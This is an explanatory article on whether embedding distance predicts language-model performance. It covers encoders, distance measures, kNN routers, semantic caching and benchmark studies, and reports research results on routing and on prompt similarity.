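# Embedding distance as a proxy for model performance, and why small embedding changes can alter outputs drastically

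## Embeddings, distance and what it means for distance to predict performance

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together, so the distance between embeddings is useful for search, grouping documents and finding duplicates. Engineers also use this distance to predict how well a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, will perform. If the model answered one question correctly and a new question has nearly the same embedding, they guess that it will answer the new question correctly too. This guess is often right, and making an embedding takes far less computation than running a large model and grading its answer. But the guess can be badly wrong for a particular pair of texts, and a tiny change to an embedding inside a model can completely change the output. Whether these facts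 conflict depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the kind of prediction.

### How a text becomes a vector

Software first cuts a text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and looks up a vector for each token in a table that the model learned during training. These vectors, called input embeddings, go into the model's first layer. The layers are processing steps that run in sequence, often several dozen of them, and each one mixes some information from the other tokens into a token's vector. A token's vector at a later layer is called its hidden state. The word "bank" has the same input embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but its hidden states differ.

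A ten-token sentence therefore has ten vectors at every layer, but comparing whole sentences requires a single vector for each. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, write the usual method as a weighted sum, x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the hidden state of token i, often from the last layer. Practitioners call this step pooling, and the result is a sentence embedding. Equal weights give the plain average. In models like Google's BERT, where every token can draw on every other, many developers put all the weight on a special first token. In GPT-type models, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so only the last token can draw on the whole text, and it usually gets all the weight.

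Pooling by itself gives a usable vector, and further training improves it a good deal. The standard method is contrastive. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a title and its article, and set each pair against N unrelated texts. For a text x with partner y⁺ and unrelated texts yᵢ⁻, training minimises

−log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, yᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

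where s is a similarity score and τ a constant that sets how sharply the formula separates near misses from distant ones. The fraction approaches 1 when x is far more similar to its partner than to anything else, so training pulls partners together and pushes the rest apart. The product is an encoder: a separate model that turns a whole text into one embedding for measuring similarity. The open encoders that Zhang and colleagues list produce vectors of between 312 and 4,096 numbers. Nothing in the formula refers to whether some other model can answer the question. If distance predicts that as well, it does so as a by-product.

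### The encoder's space and the model's own space

People use "the embedding" for both the encoder's vector and the vectors inside the model under test, which causes a lot of confusion. The model under test never receives the encoder's vector. For example, the router in *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), a system that chooses which of several models should answer a query, embeds each query with Gemini Embedding 2, finds the nearest questions that already have scores, and picks the model that did best on them. The candidate models play no part in that search. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which studies factual consistency under paraphrase, instead measures the distance between a question and its paraphrase inside a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. It uses the hidden state of the final token at layer 18 of 36.

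The choice of vector affects how well a router performs. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, kept the prompts, candidate models and routing rules fixed and changed only the vector. They compared an encoder, GTE-Qwen2-7B-instruct, with the hidden state of the last token at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both vectors have 3,584 numbers, but they produce different neighbours. On question types missing from the router's training data, switching from the encoder to the hidden state raised a simple nearest-neighbour router's average utility (the score of the chosen answers minus a penalty for cost) from 0.6615 to 0.7007 on one benchmark and from 0.7529 to 0.7731 on another. The hidden states came from a single model but were used to route among pools of 11 and 13 candidates, so the experiment gives little evidence about distances inside the candidates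 themselves.

"A small change to the embedding" is ambiguous for the same reason. Swapping one word may barely change the encoder's vector, but it replaces one of the model's input embeddings. If an experimenter changes the input embeddings directly, the new vectors may not match any token, so there is no text for the encoder to embed.

### Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

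cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Euclidean distance, ‖a − b‖, is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. Cosine ignores length, so the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 1 even though the Euclidean distance between them is 9.

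For vectors of length 1 the two measures carry the same information. Expanding the square gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b) = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

so a cosine of 0.98 means a squared distance of 0.04 and a distance of 0.2. As Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, points out, both measures then return identical nearest neighbours. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1 by default, so for its users the choice makes no difference to rankings. Biton and Friedman (2026), in *From Exact Hits to Close Enough*, give some reference points: a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, √2 to perpendicular vectors and 2 to opposite ones. A cosine of 0.98 sounds like a gap of two per cent, yet in distance it is about a seventh of the way to perpendicular. Hidden states come with no fixed length, and there the two measures can rank the same pairs differently.

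The meaning of a distance also depends on how the model was trained. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in 2024 that in some recommender models, rescaling the embedding coordinates can change the cosines without changing any predictions. In a reply, Bouhsine accepts this result but attributes it to training that never constrained the angles. Encoders that use unit-length vectors during training avoid this problem and have stable cosines, but that alone doesn't mean the cosines predict test scores.

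### What counts as performance

Performance on one item is the score r(x, m) that model m gets on text x. It is usually between 0 and 1, or either 0 or 1 when answers are graded right or wrong. Performance on a dataset is normally the average of the item scores. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, arrange the item scores in a table with one row per prompt and one column per model, and call each row a performance vector. With four models, a question that only the first two get right has the performance vector (1, 1, 0, 0). Their table for ANLI, a benchmark of deliberately difficult inference questions, has 1,200 rows and 12 columns. Ailem and colleagues distinguish the similarity of two performance vectors from the semantic similarity of the two prompts, which they compute from embeddings.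 Using embedding distance as a proxy for performance assumes that semantic similarity predicts performance similarity.

The meaning of a result depends on which sort of performance it concerns. A model can average 70% on two datasets and fail on different kinds of question in each. Comparing performance vectors by correlation can also miss a uniform change in scores. If three models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on one question and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on another, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every model did worse by 0.4. This hardly matters for choosing the best model, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether an answer will be right.

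### What people compare

Four comparisons are common in practice.

- Question to question. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, takes pairs of benchmark questions and asks whether the same models do well on both when the questions lie close together.
- Wording to wording. The task stays fixed and the phrasing changes. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave models that grade other models' answers five phrasings of the same grading instruction and measured how far the grades agreed.
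- Training data to test data. Here the distance runs from new material to the material on which someone built a model or a predictor, and a large distance is a warning of lower accuracy. Li recommends a version for single queries: if the k-th nearest known question is unusually far away, treat the prediction with caution.
- One representation of a sentence to another. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, kept the sentence itself fixed and compared the average of its token vectors, the vector of a special first token and the vector of a random token. They asked whether representations that lie close together do equally well on 216 linguistic tasks.

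Results from one comparison may not hold for another. Nastase and Merlo found that all three RoBERTa representations were close together but performed very differently. They measured performance by how well a probe, a small classifier, could extract linguistic properties from a vector, which is quite different from measuring whether a chatbot answers a question correctly.

### A tendency on average and a guarantee for every pair

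"Distance predicts performance" can mean that texts with closer embeddings tend to have more similar scores. It can also mean that any two texts within some small distance of each other have scores that differ by only a little. A single exception disproves the second claim but not the first.

An invented example shows how much the readings differ. Someone takes 400 pairs of questions, 100 at each of four distances, and checks whether a model gets the same result on both members of a pair, either right on both or wrong on both. The results match for 95 pairs at distance 0.1, 85 at 0.4, 70 at 0.8 and 55 at 1.2. This is a strong tendency, with a correlation of −1.00 to two decimal places between the four distances and the four shares. But the results still differ for five pairs at distance 0.1, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.995. One of these pairs might be "Is 97 a prime number?" and "Is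 91 a prime number?", where the model says yes both times but is wrong about 91, which is 7 × 13. The results differ there because the correct answer changed while the output stayed the same. Since all 100 pairs are at the same distance, no distance cutoff can exclude those five and keep the other 95.

In the same figures, the correlation between distance and a matching result is only about −0.36 across the 400 individual pairs. Averaging within each group hides the exceptions, which a guarantee would have to rule out. Li defines locality as the property that texts close in embedding space get similar scores from the same model, and the definition covers any two queries. Li's evidence, however, is about averages. Li sorted pairs of questions into bins by distance and reported correlations between distance and agreement of −0.815 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and −0.875 on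 GSM, a set of school mathematics problems. These correlations are good evidence of a tendency, but they don't test whether locality holds for every pair.

Often, distance only needs to predict performance on average. A router that averages over 100 neighbours can tolerate a handful of misleading ones. A semantic cache is less tolerant because it returns the stored answer to a past query when a new query lies close enough, so each bad match gives a user a wrong answer. Biton and Friedman tested cutoffs at distances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) argues that if a query that needs a different answer lies as close to the stored query as one that needs the same answer, every cutoff that accepts the good match also accepts the bad one. Adding a constraint to a question can easily cause this, because "flights to Rome" and "flights to Rome without a stopover" are nearly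 the same text but need different answers. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites findings from an earlier system, vCache, that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily.

Rewording can cause the opposite failure, in which the correct answer stays the same but the output changes. In Subasic and colleagues' study, the grading instructions had encoder similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, and human annotators judged that they described the same task. Yet agreement between the resulting grades ranged from 0.0 to 0.7 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is clear evidence that high similarity does not guarantee consistent outputs. The correlation between similarity and agreement was also close to zero (−0.11), but every pair fell within a very narrow range of similarity, so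 this is weaker evidence than it looks against a general tendency for more similar instructions to produce more consistent grades.

### Random and adversarial perturbations

A perturbation is a small vector δ added to an embedding x, so that the model computes its output from x + δ. For a random perturbation, the experimenter fixes the length of δ and draws its direction at random. For an adversarial perturbation, the length can be the same, but the experimenter picks the direction that changes the output most, usually by following the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output responds to each coordinate. The choice of direction matters greatly in a space with thousands of dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The cosine between the two averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√n, which is about 0.017 for n = 3,584. If a model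 is sensitive along one particular direction, a random perturbation of length 0.2 typically moves the embedding only about 0.003 along it, while an adversarial one moves it the full 0.2, about sixty times as far. The effect on the output depends on how steeply it responds (the Lipschitz constant bounds this) and on the margin, the distance to the nearest point where the model's decision changes. A model can therefore pass thousands of random trials and still change its answer under a chosen perturbation of the same length. Random trials test the average reading, while an adversarial search tests the every-pair reading by looking for one close pair that violates it.

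## Predicting a model's score on a question from its nearest neighbours

The simplest way to predict a model's score from embedding distance is with a k-nearest-neighbours (kNN) router. It assumes that each model will do about as well on a new question as it did on the most similar questions with known scores. The aim is to get a good answer at a reasonable price without paying to run every model.

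### How a kNN router chooses a model

Before routing starts, developers run every candidate model on a few hundred or a few thousand questions, grade the answers and record what each answer cost. For a new question x, the router does the following.

1. It computes the embedding of x with an encoder.
2. It finds the k scored questions whose embeddings are closest to that of x.
3. It averages each model's scores, and each model's costs, over those k questions.
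4. It multiplies the average cost by a penalty λ and subtracts the result from the average score.
5. It sends x to the model with the highest total.

If x₁ to xₖ are the neighbours, r is the score and c is the cost in dollars, the estimated utility of model m is

û(x, m) = (1/k) Σ r(xᵢ, m) − λ · (1/k) Σ c(xᵢ, m)

Here is an invented example with k = 5 and three models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
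|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbour 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average score | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average cost | $0.010 | $0.002 | $0.0005 |

If cost doesn't matter (λ = 0), the router picks A. At λ = 30, saving one cent is worth 0.3 of a correct answer. The totals are then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for A, 0.6 − 0.06 = 0.54 for B and 0.4 − 0.015 = 0.385 for C, so the router picks B. It switches from A to B at λ = 25.

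The 0.6 for model B is a forecast of its average score on questions like this one. B will get the new question either right or wrong, so the forecast will be off by 0.4 or 0.6. Increasing k, the number of neighbours, makes the average steadier but brings in questions further from the new one. An average of k right-or-wrong results has a sampling error of up to 1/(2√k), which is 0.16 for ten neighbours and 0.05 for a hundred.

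### What locality requires

Li's definition of locality sets out what would have to be true for the neighbours to be reliable. For any two queries x₁ and x₂ and any model m,

d(x₁, x₂) < δ implies |u(x₁, m) − u(x₂, m)| < ε(δ)

where d is the embedding distance and u is the true utility, meaning the score minus the penalised cost. The tolerance ε(δ) grows with δ and equals 0 at δ = 0, so the closer two queries are, the less any model's utility may differ between them.

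This definition does not work well for right-or-wrong scores. If we ignore cost, two scores can differ only by 0 or 1. When ε(δ) is below 1, the definition therefore requires the same result on every pair of questions within δ of each other. If the questions in a benchmark form a chain with gaps smaller than δ, the model has to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If ε(δ) is 1 or more, the definition rules out very little. A more realistic assumption, which is standard in the statistics of nearest neighbours, is that the average score of the questions around a point changes smoothly as the point moves. This allows individual questions to be exceptions, and a kNN router needs only the average.

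Li uses the strict definition to prove how many scored questions a router needs. Suppose balls of radius δ/2 cover the embedding space and each contains at least k scored questions. Any new question then has at least k scored neighbours within δ of it. By locality, each neighbour's utility is within ε(δ) of the new question's, and so is their average. The router can overrate the model it picks by at most ε(δ) and underrate the best model by at most ε(δ), so it loses at most 2ε(δ). The number of balls grows as 1/δᵈ, where the exponent d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. To succeed with probability 1 − α, the router needs on the order of (C/δᵈ) · log(1/α) scored questions, for some constant C. The proof also assumes that no ball is too rare in the stream of queries, which is doubtful for unusual questions.

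Li estimated intrinsic dimensions d of about 2 to 28 for the RouterBench data, far below each vector's 768 dimensions. But halving δ multiplies the required sample by 2ᵈ, which is 4 when d is 2 and about 268 million when d is 28. At the upper end of that range, no realistic collection of scored questions would be large enough.

In the other half of the theorem, Li claims that a neural router with L layers needs at least on the order of L/ε(δ)² samples, and argues from this that kNN needs fewer when the dimension is low and scores change slowly. This half is less convincing because the proof relies on generalisation bounds, which normally show how many samples are enough for a network to learn, and that may be far more than the network needs.

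### Why binned correlations look so strong

The evidence for locality comes from Li, who found binned correlations between embedding distance and agreement of −0.815 on ARC-Challenge and −0.875 on GSM. Two questions agree when the same models do relatively well on both, measured by the correlation between the questions' performance vectors. The data come from RouterBench, a collection of benchmark questions with recorded answers from 11 models from 2023.

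Binning can produce figures like these from a very weak relation. Suppose distance explains only 1% of the variation in agreement across individual pairs of questions, which is a correlation of −0.1. If the total variance is 1, averaging the pairs in bins of 1,000 leaves the variance explained by distance at 0.01 but reduces the remaining variance from 0.99 to about 0.001. Distance then explains 91% of the variation between bins, so the correlation rises in strength to about −0.95. Large bins are easy to fill because the 1,470 ARC-Challenge questions that Torti and colleagues took from RouterBench make more than a million pairs.

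Distance can therefore be nearly useless for predicting whether a particular pair will agree, even when the binned correlation is −0.8. The correlation also doesn't show how well a router will work, which can only really be tested by running one.

### How kNN compares with other routers

Li ran that test on ten pools of models, drawn from RouterBench and three public leaderboards. For each router, Li varied λ, plotted the average score at each level of cost and took the area under the curve on a scale up to 100. Choosing models at random scored 40.35. An oracle, which uses all the scores to pick the best model for each question, scored 64.91. kNN with 100 neighbours scored 52.68, almost exactly halfway between them. With ten neighbours it scored 49.23, so the steadier average from using more neighbours outweighed the disadvantage of including less similar questions.

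More complicated routers did no better. A graph neural network scored 51.82 and a small feed-forward network 51.71. The best result, 53.14, came from linear regression on the same embeddings. The title of Li's paper says that simple kNN beats complex learned routers, but a fairer summary is that kNN roughly matches linear regression. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because always sending questions to one good model will usually beat it, and the comparison did not include that option.

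The result also depends on averaging the neighbours' scores. In a second version of the test, each neighbour voted for its best model instead, and kNN came last. It scored 38.98 with 100 neighbours and 39.75 with ten, while the other routers scored between 42.32 and 43.31. Li trusts this version less because it uses only three cost settings and can give a router a higher score just for choosing expensive models. Voting also ignores how much better the winning model was.

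In June 2026, Lu, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Routing Plateau*, a much larger comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks with six encoders. When cost was left out, kNN averaged 76.95% accuracy, compared with 77.01% for the best method. kNN ranked first or second on four of the benchmarks, and on the fifth it was third by 0.02 points. Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the top five methods on any benchmark they could test. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

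Little of the oracle's lead over the best router came from luck on the one benchmark where Lu and colleagues tested this. Models give varying answers to the same question, and an oracle that sees the results benefits whenever a model happens to answer correctly. To reduce this effect, Lu and colleagues sampled ten answers per model and used the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of its lead remained. There are therefore many questions where a different model would have been reliably better, and none of the routers identifies them.

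Lu and colleagues argue that the routers mostly learn which models are good overall. Their evidence comes from hard questions, defined as those that at most three models, or at most 30% of a larger pool, answer correctly. The routers chose the generally strong models about as often on these questions as on the rest, although the models that answered correctly were spread much more evenly across the pool. On a benchmark of nine more recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, hard questions made up 14% of the total but 65% of the shortfall from the oracle. On the same benchmark, kNN ranked a model that answered correctly above one that didn't 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and between 63.7% and 66.7% for the learned routers.

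Routers with nearly equal accuracy often choose different models. On SPROUT, a collection with 13 candidate models, pairs of leading routers chose different models for between 16% and 70% of the questions, yet their accuracy typically differed by only 0.27 points, because one router's gains over the other nearly cancelled out its losses. A router's high average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it chose the right model for any particular question.

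Adding scored questions brings neighbours closer, but it may improve predictions only slightly. When Lu and colleagues increased the number of scored questions from 23,027 to 302,371 and used a larger encoder, kNN improved by 0.49 points, to 69.38%. Eight learned routers that also adapted the encoder to the task gained 1.24 points on average and ended at the same 69.38%, still 13.27 points below the oracle. One possible reason for the small gain is the geometry in Li's theorem. In a space of intrinsic dimension d, thirteen times as many points bring neighbours closer by a factor of about 13 to the power 1/d, a reduction in distance of only 23% in ten dimensions and 9% in 28. Another possibility, which Lu and colleagues favour, is that a question's text doesn't contain enough information about which model will fail on it. They suggest giving routers the beginning of a model's attempt as input.

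### Most of the benefit comes from recognising the benchmark

The October 2026 study by Torti and colleagues gives the most detailed account of what the neighbours contribute. It uses RouterBench and SPROUT, which are both collections of smaller benchmarks. The study's version of RouterBench combines seven of them, including MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (the school mathematics problems that Li calls GSM) and MBPP (programming tasks). SPROUT combines six.

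The study's first test was the usual kind, in which new questions come from the same benchmarks as the scored ones. On RouterBench, 95.5% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours in the encoder's space came from its own benchmark, compared with 29.6% under random selection. On SPROUT, the figures were 97.3% and 31.9%.

This suggests a much cruder router, which Torti and colleagues built. It ignores the question itself and uses whichever model has done best on the question's benchmark and subject. On RouterBench, its average utility over 13 cost penalties was 0.7229, compared with 0.6994 for always using the best single model and 0.7282 for kNN. Knowing only the benchmark and subject therefore gave about four fifths of kNN's improvement over the best single model, and about the same proportion on SPROUT. kNN chose a different model from the crude router on 29% of RouterBench questions and 48%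 of SPROUT questions, but this raised average utility by only 0.0054 and 0.0065, respectively.

On RouterBench, the improvement also came mainly from finding cheaper models that were good enough, rather than from getting more answers right. With no cost penalty, kNN scored 0.7925, the best single model 0.7922 and the oracle 0.9194. kNN had a larger lead on SPROUT, where it scored 0.8665 with no cost penalty, against 0.8434 for the best single model.

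Torti and colleagues also tested whether embedding distance predicts differences in difficulty between questions from the same benchmark and subject. They measured a question's difficulty by the share of candidate models that solved it. On RouterBench, these shares differed by an average of 0.2565 between two random questions on the same subject, and by 0.2463 between a question and its ten nearest neighbours in that subject, only 4% less. On SPROUT the reduction was 25%, though some of that may come from finer groups of questions that the subject labels don't distinguish. So on RouterBench, at least, the embeddings capture a question's topic very well but contain very little information about its difficulty.

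### Questions from a benchmark the router has never seen

If most of the benefit comes from recognising the benchmark, kNN should lose most of that benefit on an unfamiliar benchmark. To test this, Torti and colleagues removed each benchmark in turn from the scored questions, then routed its questions using only the others. The table gives the average utility over 13 cost penalties. Ridge regression is a linear regression that discourages large weights. The hidden-state row uses layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of the encoder.

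| Rule | RouterBench, familiar | RouterBench, held out | SPROUT, familiar | SPROUT, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6994 | 0.6618 | 0.7868 | 0.7575 |
| kNN, encoder | 0.7282 | 0.6615 | 0.8187 | 0.7529 |
| Ridge regression, encoder | 0.7290 | 0.6796 | 0.8179 | 0.7674 |
| kNN, hidden state | 0.7352 | 0.7007 | 0.8206 | 0.7731 |
| Oracle | 0.9033 | 0.9030 | 0.9605 | 0.9601 |

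With the encoder, kNN no longer beat the baseline of always using the best single model. It scored 0.6615 on RouterBench, against 0.6618 for the baseline, and did slightly worse than the baseline on SPROUT.

When a question's own benchmark was removed, most of its neighbours came from one other benchmark, which supplied 78.4% of them on average on RouterBench and 84.1% on SPROUT. This was seldom the most useful benchmark. Torti and colleagues worked out afterwards which of the remaining benchmarks best predicted the differences between models on the held-out questions. On RouterBench, that benchmark was also the main supplier of neighbours in 7 of 91 combinations of benchmark and cost penalty, whereas picking at random among the six remaining benchmarks would match about 15 times. On SPROUT, the two matched in 21 of 78 combinations, where chance would again give about 15. The combinations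 overlap heavily, so these counts are rough, but they don't support the idea that the closest benchmark is the best one to learn from.

The effect on score predictions was worse than the tie in utility suggests. On held-out RouterBench questions, the mean squared error of the neighbours' average score was 0.2061. Predicting each model's overall average for every question, and so ignoring the question completely, gave an error of 0.1899. The figures for SPROUT were 0.2073 and 0.1921. Here the nearest neighbours were actively misleading, even though nobody had edited the questions to attack the router. (Forecasting a model's accuracy on the whole of a new dataset is a different problem, since errors on single questions can cancel.)

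### Topic and answer format

The encoder grouped questions by topic, which is a poor guide to how models behave when the form of the answer changes. GSM8K problems, for example, require a worked solution, but most of their neighbours in the encoder's space came from MMLU, which is multiple-choice. In the hidden-state space, their neighbours came mainly from MBPP and from MT-Bench, a small set of open-ended requests. These look less like school mathematics, but they also call for free-form answers. Switching to the hidden-state space raised utility on GSM8K from 0.4125 to 0.5723.

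The same change happened across both collections. Torti and colleagues labelled each benchmark as either multiple-choice or free-form. With the encoder, 76.4% of a held-out RouterBench question's neighbours had the same format as the question, and with the hidden state 99.9% did. On SPROUT the share rose from 58.9% to 90.2%. This fits the two models' training. The encoder was trained to match texts by similarity, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to produce responses, so by the last token of a prompt it probably represents what kind of response should follow. Format matching also explains why the encoder did well on familiar benchmarks, where nearly all the neighbours came from the question's own benchmark and so had the same format.

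Torti and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from format alone by keeping the encoder but allowing only neighbours with the same answer format. On RouterBench, utility rose from 0.6615 to 0.6974, about 92% of the way to the 0.7007 reached with the hidden state. On SPROUT, it rose from 0.7529 to 0.7584, only 27% of the way to 0.7731. The restriction also changes which benchmarks can supply neighbours, so it doesn't isolate the effect of format, but something other than format must still account for most of the gain on SPROUT, and they don't identify what.

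Format affects cost as well as accuracy, presumably because a worked solution is longer than a single-letter answer. When Torti and colleagues replaced only the encoder's cost estimates with those from the hidden state, utility on RouterBench rose to 0.6965. Replacing only the score estimates gave 0.6754. On SPROUT, replacing only the score estimates gave the higher utility, 0.7709 against 0.7560 for replacing only the cost estimates.

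The improvement to 0.7007 came from layer 21, which the researchers picked after looking at RouterBench results, but every layer from 15 to 28 beat the encoder on both collections. However, GSM8K accounts for about seven eighths of the gain, though it has only 7,450 of the 34,771 RouterBench questions. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles in SPROUT, the hidden state scored 0.0351 lower than the encoder. When cost carried no penalty, no router in the study beat the best single model on held-out benchmarks, and kNN with the hidden state scored 0.7854 on RouterBench, below the single model's 0.7921. The study also tested only one encoder against one language model, so the advantage may not hold for every pair.

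The encoder's vectors contained useful information that kNN did not use. Torti and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate how strongly a new question resembled each known benchmark, then averaged each model's results across all the benchmarks, weighted by those estimates. With the same encoder, this rule scored 0.7006 on held-out RouterBench questions, about the same as kNN with the hidden state. On SPROUT it scored 0.7603, a smaller gain. This suggests kNN did poorly partly because it took nearly all its evidence from a single benchmark.

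### Why an earlier test found kNN robust

In the study by Torti and colleagues, kNN's utility on RouterBench fell by 0.0667 and ridge regression's by only 0.0494. Li had reported almost the opposite. In Li's paper, kNN lost 2.63 points when moved to unfamiliar RouterBench datasets, the smallest loss of any router, while linear regression lost 3.33. Differences between the experiments probably explain the conflict.

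Li trained each router on a single dataset and tested it on the others, so a kNN router's neighbours couldn't come from the wrong benchmark. The scored sets averaged about 655 questions, so 100 neighbours were around 15% of the available questions. The router's predictions would therefore have stayed close to each model's average on the training dataset, which made them safe to apply to a new one. Linear regression is less safe because it can extrapolate to extreme predictions for questions unlike any in its training data. Torti and colleagues gave the router all the remaining benchmarks at once, so kNN's neighbours could come mostly from an unhelpful one.

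The scoring also differed. Li measured the area under a curve traced by varying λ, and some errors in estimating cost don't change that area. If a router underestimates every cost by a factor of ten, it makes the choices at λ = 300 that it should have made at λ = 30, and the whole curve stays the same. Torti and colleagues scored each router at fixed penalties, where the same error leads the router to choose the wrong model. Poor cost estimates caused much of kNN's poor performance on RouterBench, so Li's measure may have hidden a good part of the problem.

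The method that loses least on unfamiliar data is not necessarily useful. On such data in Li's test, kNN scored 73.91 and linear regression 73.70, so kNN's smaller drop came largely from having started half a point lower. Neither score shows whether routing was worth doing. In the experiment by Torti and colleagues, the best single model also did worse on held-out RouterBench questions, because the researchers had to choose it using other benchmarks, but its loss of 0.0376 was a little over half of kNN's.

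## Similar questions and reworded questions within a benchmark

A kNN router gets most of its advantage from identifying which benchmark a question comes from. Questions within a single benchmark share a format and purpose, so embedding distance can help only by capturing finer differences between them. Rewordings of one question are a stricter test because they also share a correct answer.

### Whether similar prompts get similar results

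In 2024, Ailem and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on four benchmarks. Three have answers that are right or wrong: ANLI, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a described event) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). The fourth, CNN/Daily Mail, consists of news articles to summarize and is scored with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

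Before using any embeddings, they tested whether prompts' performance vectors were more alike than chance would produce. They shuffled each model's column in the table of scores, which kept the model's average but assigned its correct answers to random prompts. If the real vectors were no more alike than the shuffled ones, the prompts would have nothing in common for an embedding to detect. The real vectors were more alike on all four benchmarks, though not on every measure. They also formed tighter clusters according to the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one.

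| Benchmark | Prompts | Models | Silhouette, real | Silhouette, shuffled | Does prompt similarity explain performance similarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 1,200 | 12 | 0.52 | 0.21 | No |
| HellaSwag | 1,005 | 13 | 0.54 | 0.24 | No |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 14 | 0.61 | 0.29 | No |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 1,150 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.21 | Yes |

Differences in question difficulty alone could produce this first result. Shuffling removes those differences, so if some questions were hard for most models, the real vectors would look more alike than the shuffled ones. One of the measures, the average share of models with the same result on two prompts, couldn't have detected anything, because it depends only on how many prompts each model got right, which shuffling doesn't change. That is probably why its p-values were 0.52 to 0.60.

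The last column of the table comes from a regression:

s_perf(pᵢ, pⱼ) = β · s_sem(pᵢ, pⱼ) + ε

Here s_perf is the similarity of two prompts' performance vectors, s_sem is the similarity of their embeddings (from OpenAI's ada-2 encoder), and β measures how much one rises with the other. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so Ailem and colleagues ran a separate regression for each prompt, using its pairs with every other prompt. They corrected for the number of tests and compared the results with 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

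Only the news summaries showed a significant relationship between the prompts and performance. The coefficients for HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA differed detectably from those of shuffled data, but Ailem and colleagues did not consider this strong evidence. The difference is consistent with a real but very weak relationship, which is also the most likely interpretation of Li's binned correlations on other benchmarks.

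### Shared causes of failure

Unlike the other benchmarks, ANLI includes explanations from its question writers, who were asked to fool a model and say why it had gone wrong. Ailem and colleagues found that similarity between prompt embeddings did not predict performance, but similarity between explanation embeddings did.

Two of those explanations show why. In one, a tennis player won 6–2, 6–4, and the model had to add up the games she lost across both sets. In the other, an ice hockey team finished a season with 13 wins and 55 losses, and the model had to work out that the team lost about four times as often as it won. An encoder is unlikely to place the two questions especially close together, but a model that is bad at arithmetic will probably fail both. The explanations mention the arithmetic, so their embeddings can reflect it. Although people wrote the explanations about models from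 2020 or earlier, the explanations still helped predict which questions would be similarly hard for a later set of 12 models.

ANLI's creators worked hard to make its prompts diverse, so the result for that benchmark may also reflect a shortage of close pairs from which to detect a relationship. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, Ailem and colleagues suspect that the embeddings captured similarities between the answer options instead of the reasoning needed to choose among them.

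News summarisation is the exception that best fits this account. A good ROUGE score depends on picking out the right people, places and events, and articles on the same subject probably pose similar difficulties. The prompts with the strongest relationship included articles about the economy and about global warming. Topic and cause of failure overlap in this task, unlike in most question answering. ROUGE is also a continuous score, so a weak relationship is easier to detect than with right-or-wrong marks.

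This can happen even when the encoder works properly, because its training does little to make it separate a tennis question that needs addition from one that needs only a name. This may also be why the embeddings in Torti and colleagues' study captured a RouterBench question's topic so much better than its difficulty.

### How much the mix of prompts affects a benchmark

If many prompts in a benchmark test the same weakness, a model with that weakness will score badly because of a single fault. Ailem and colleagues measured this effect by weighting the prompts unequally. In one version, they grouped prompts by performance vector, then either weighted each prompt by its distance from the centre of its group or kept only one prompt per group. Some models moved by up to five places in the ranking.

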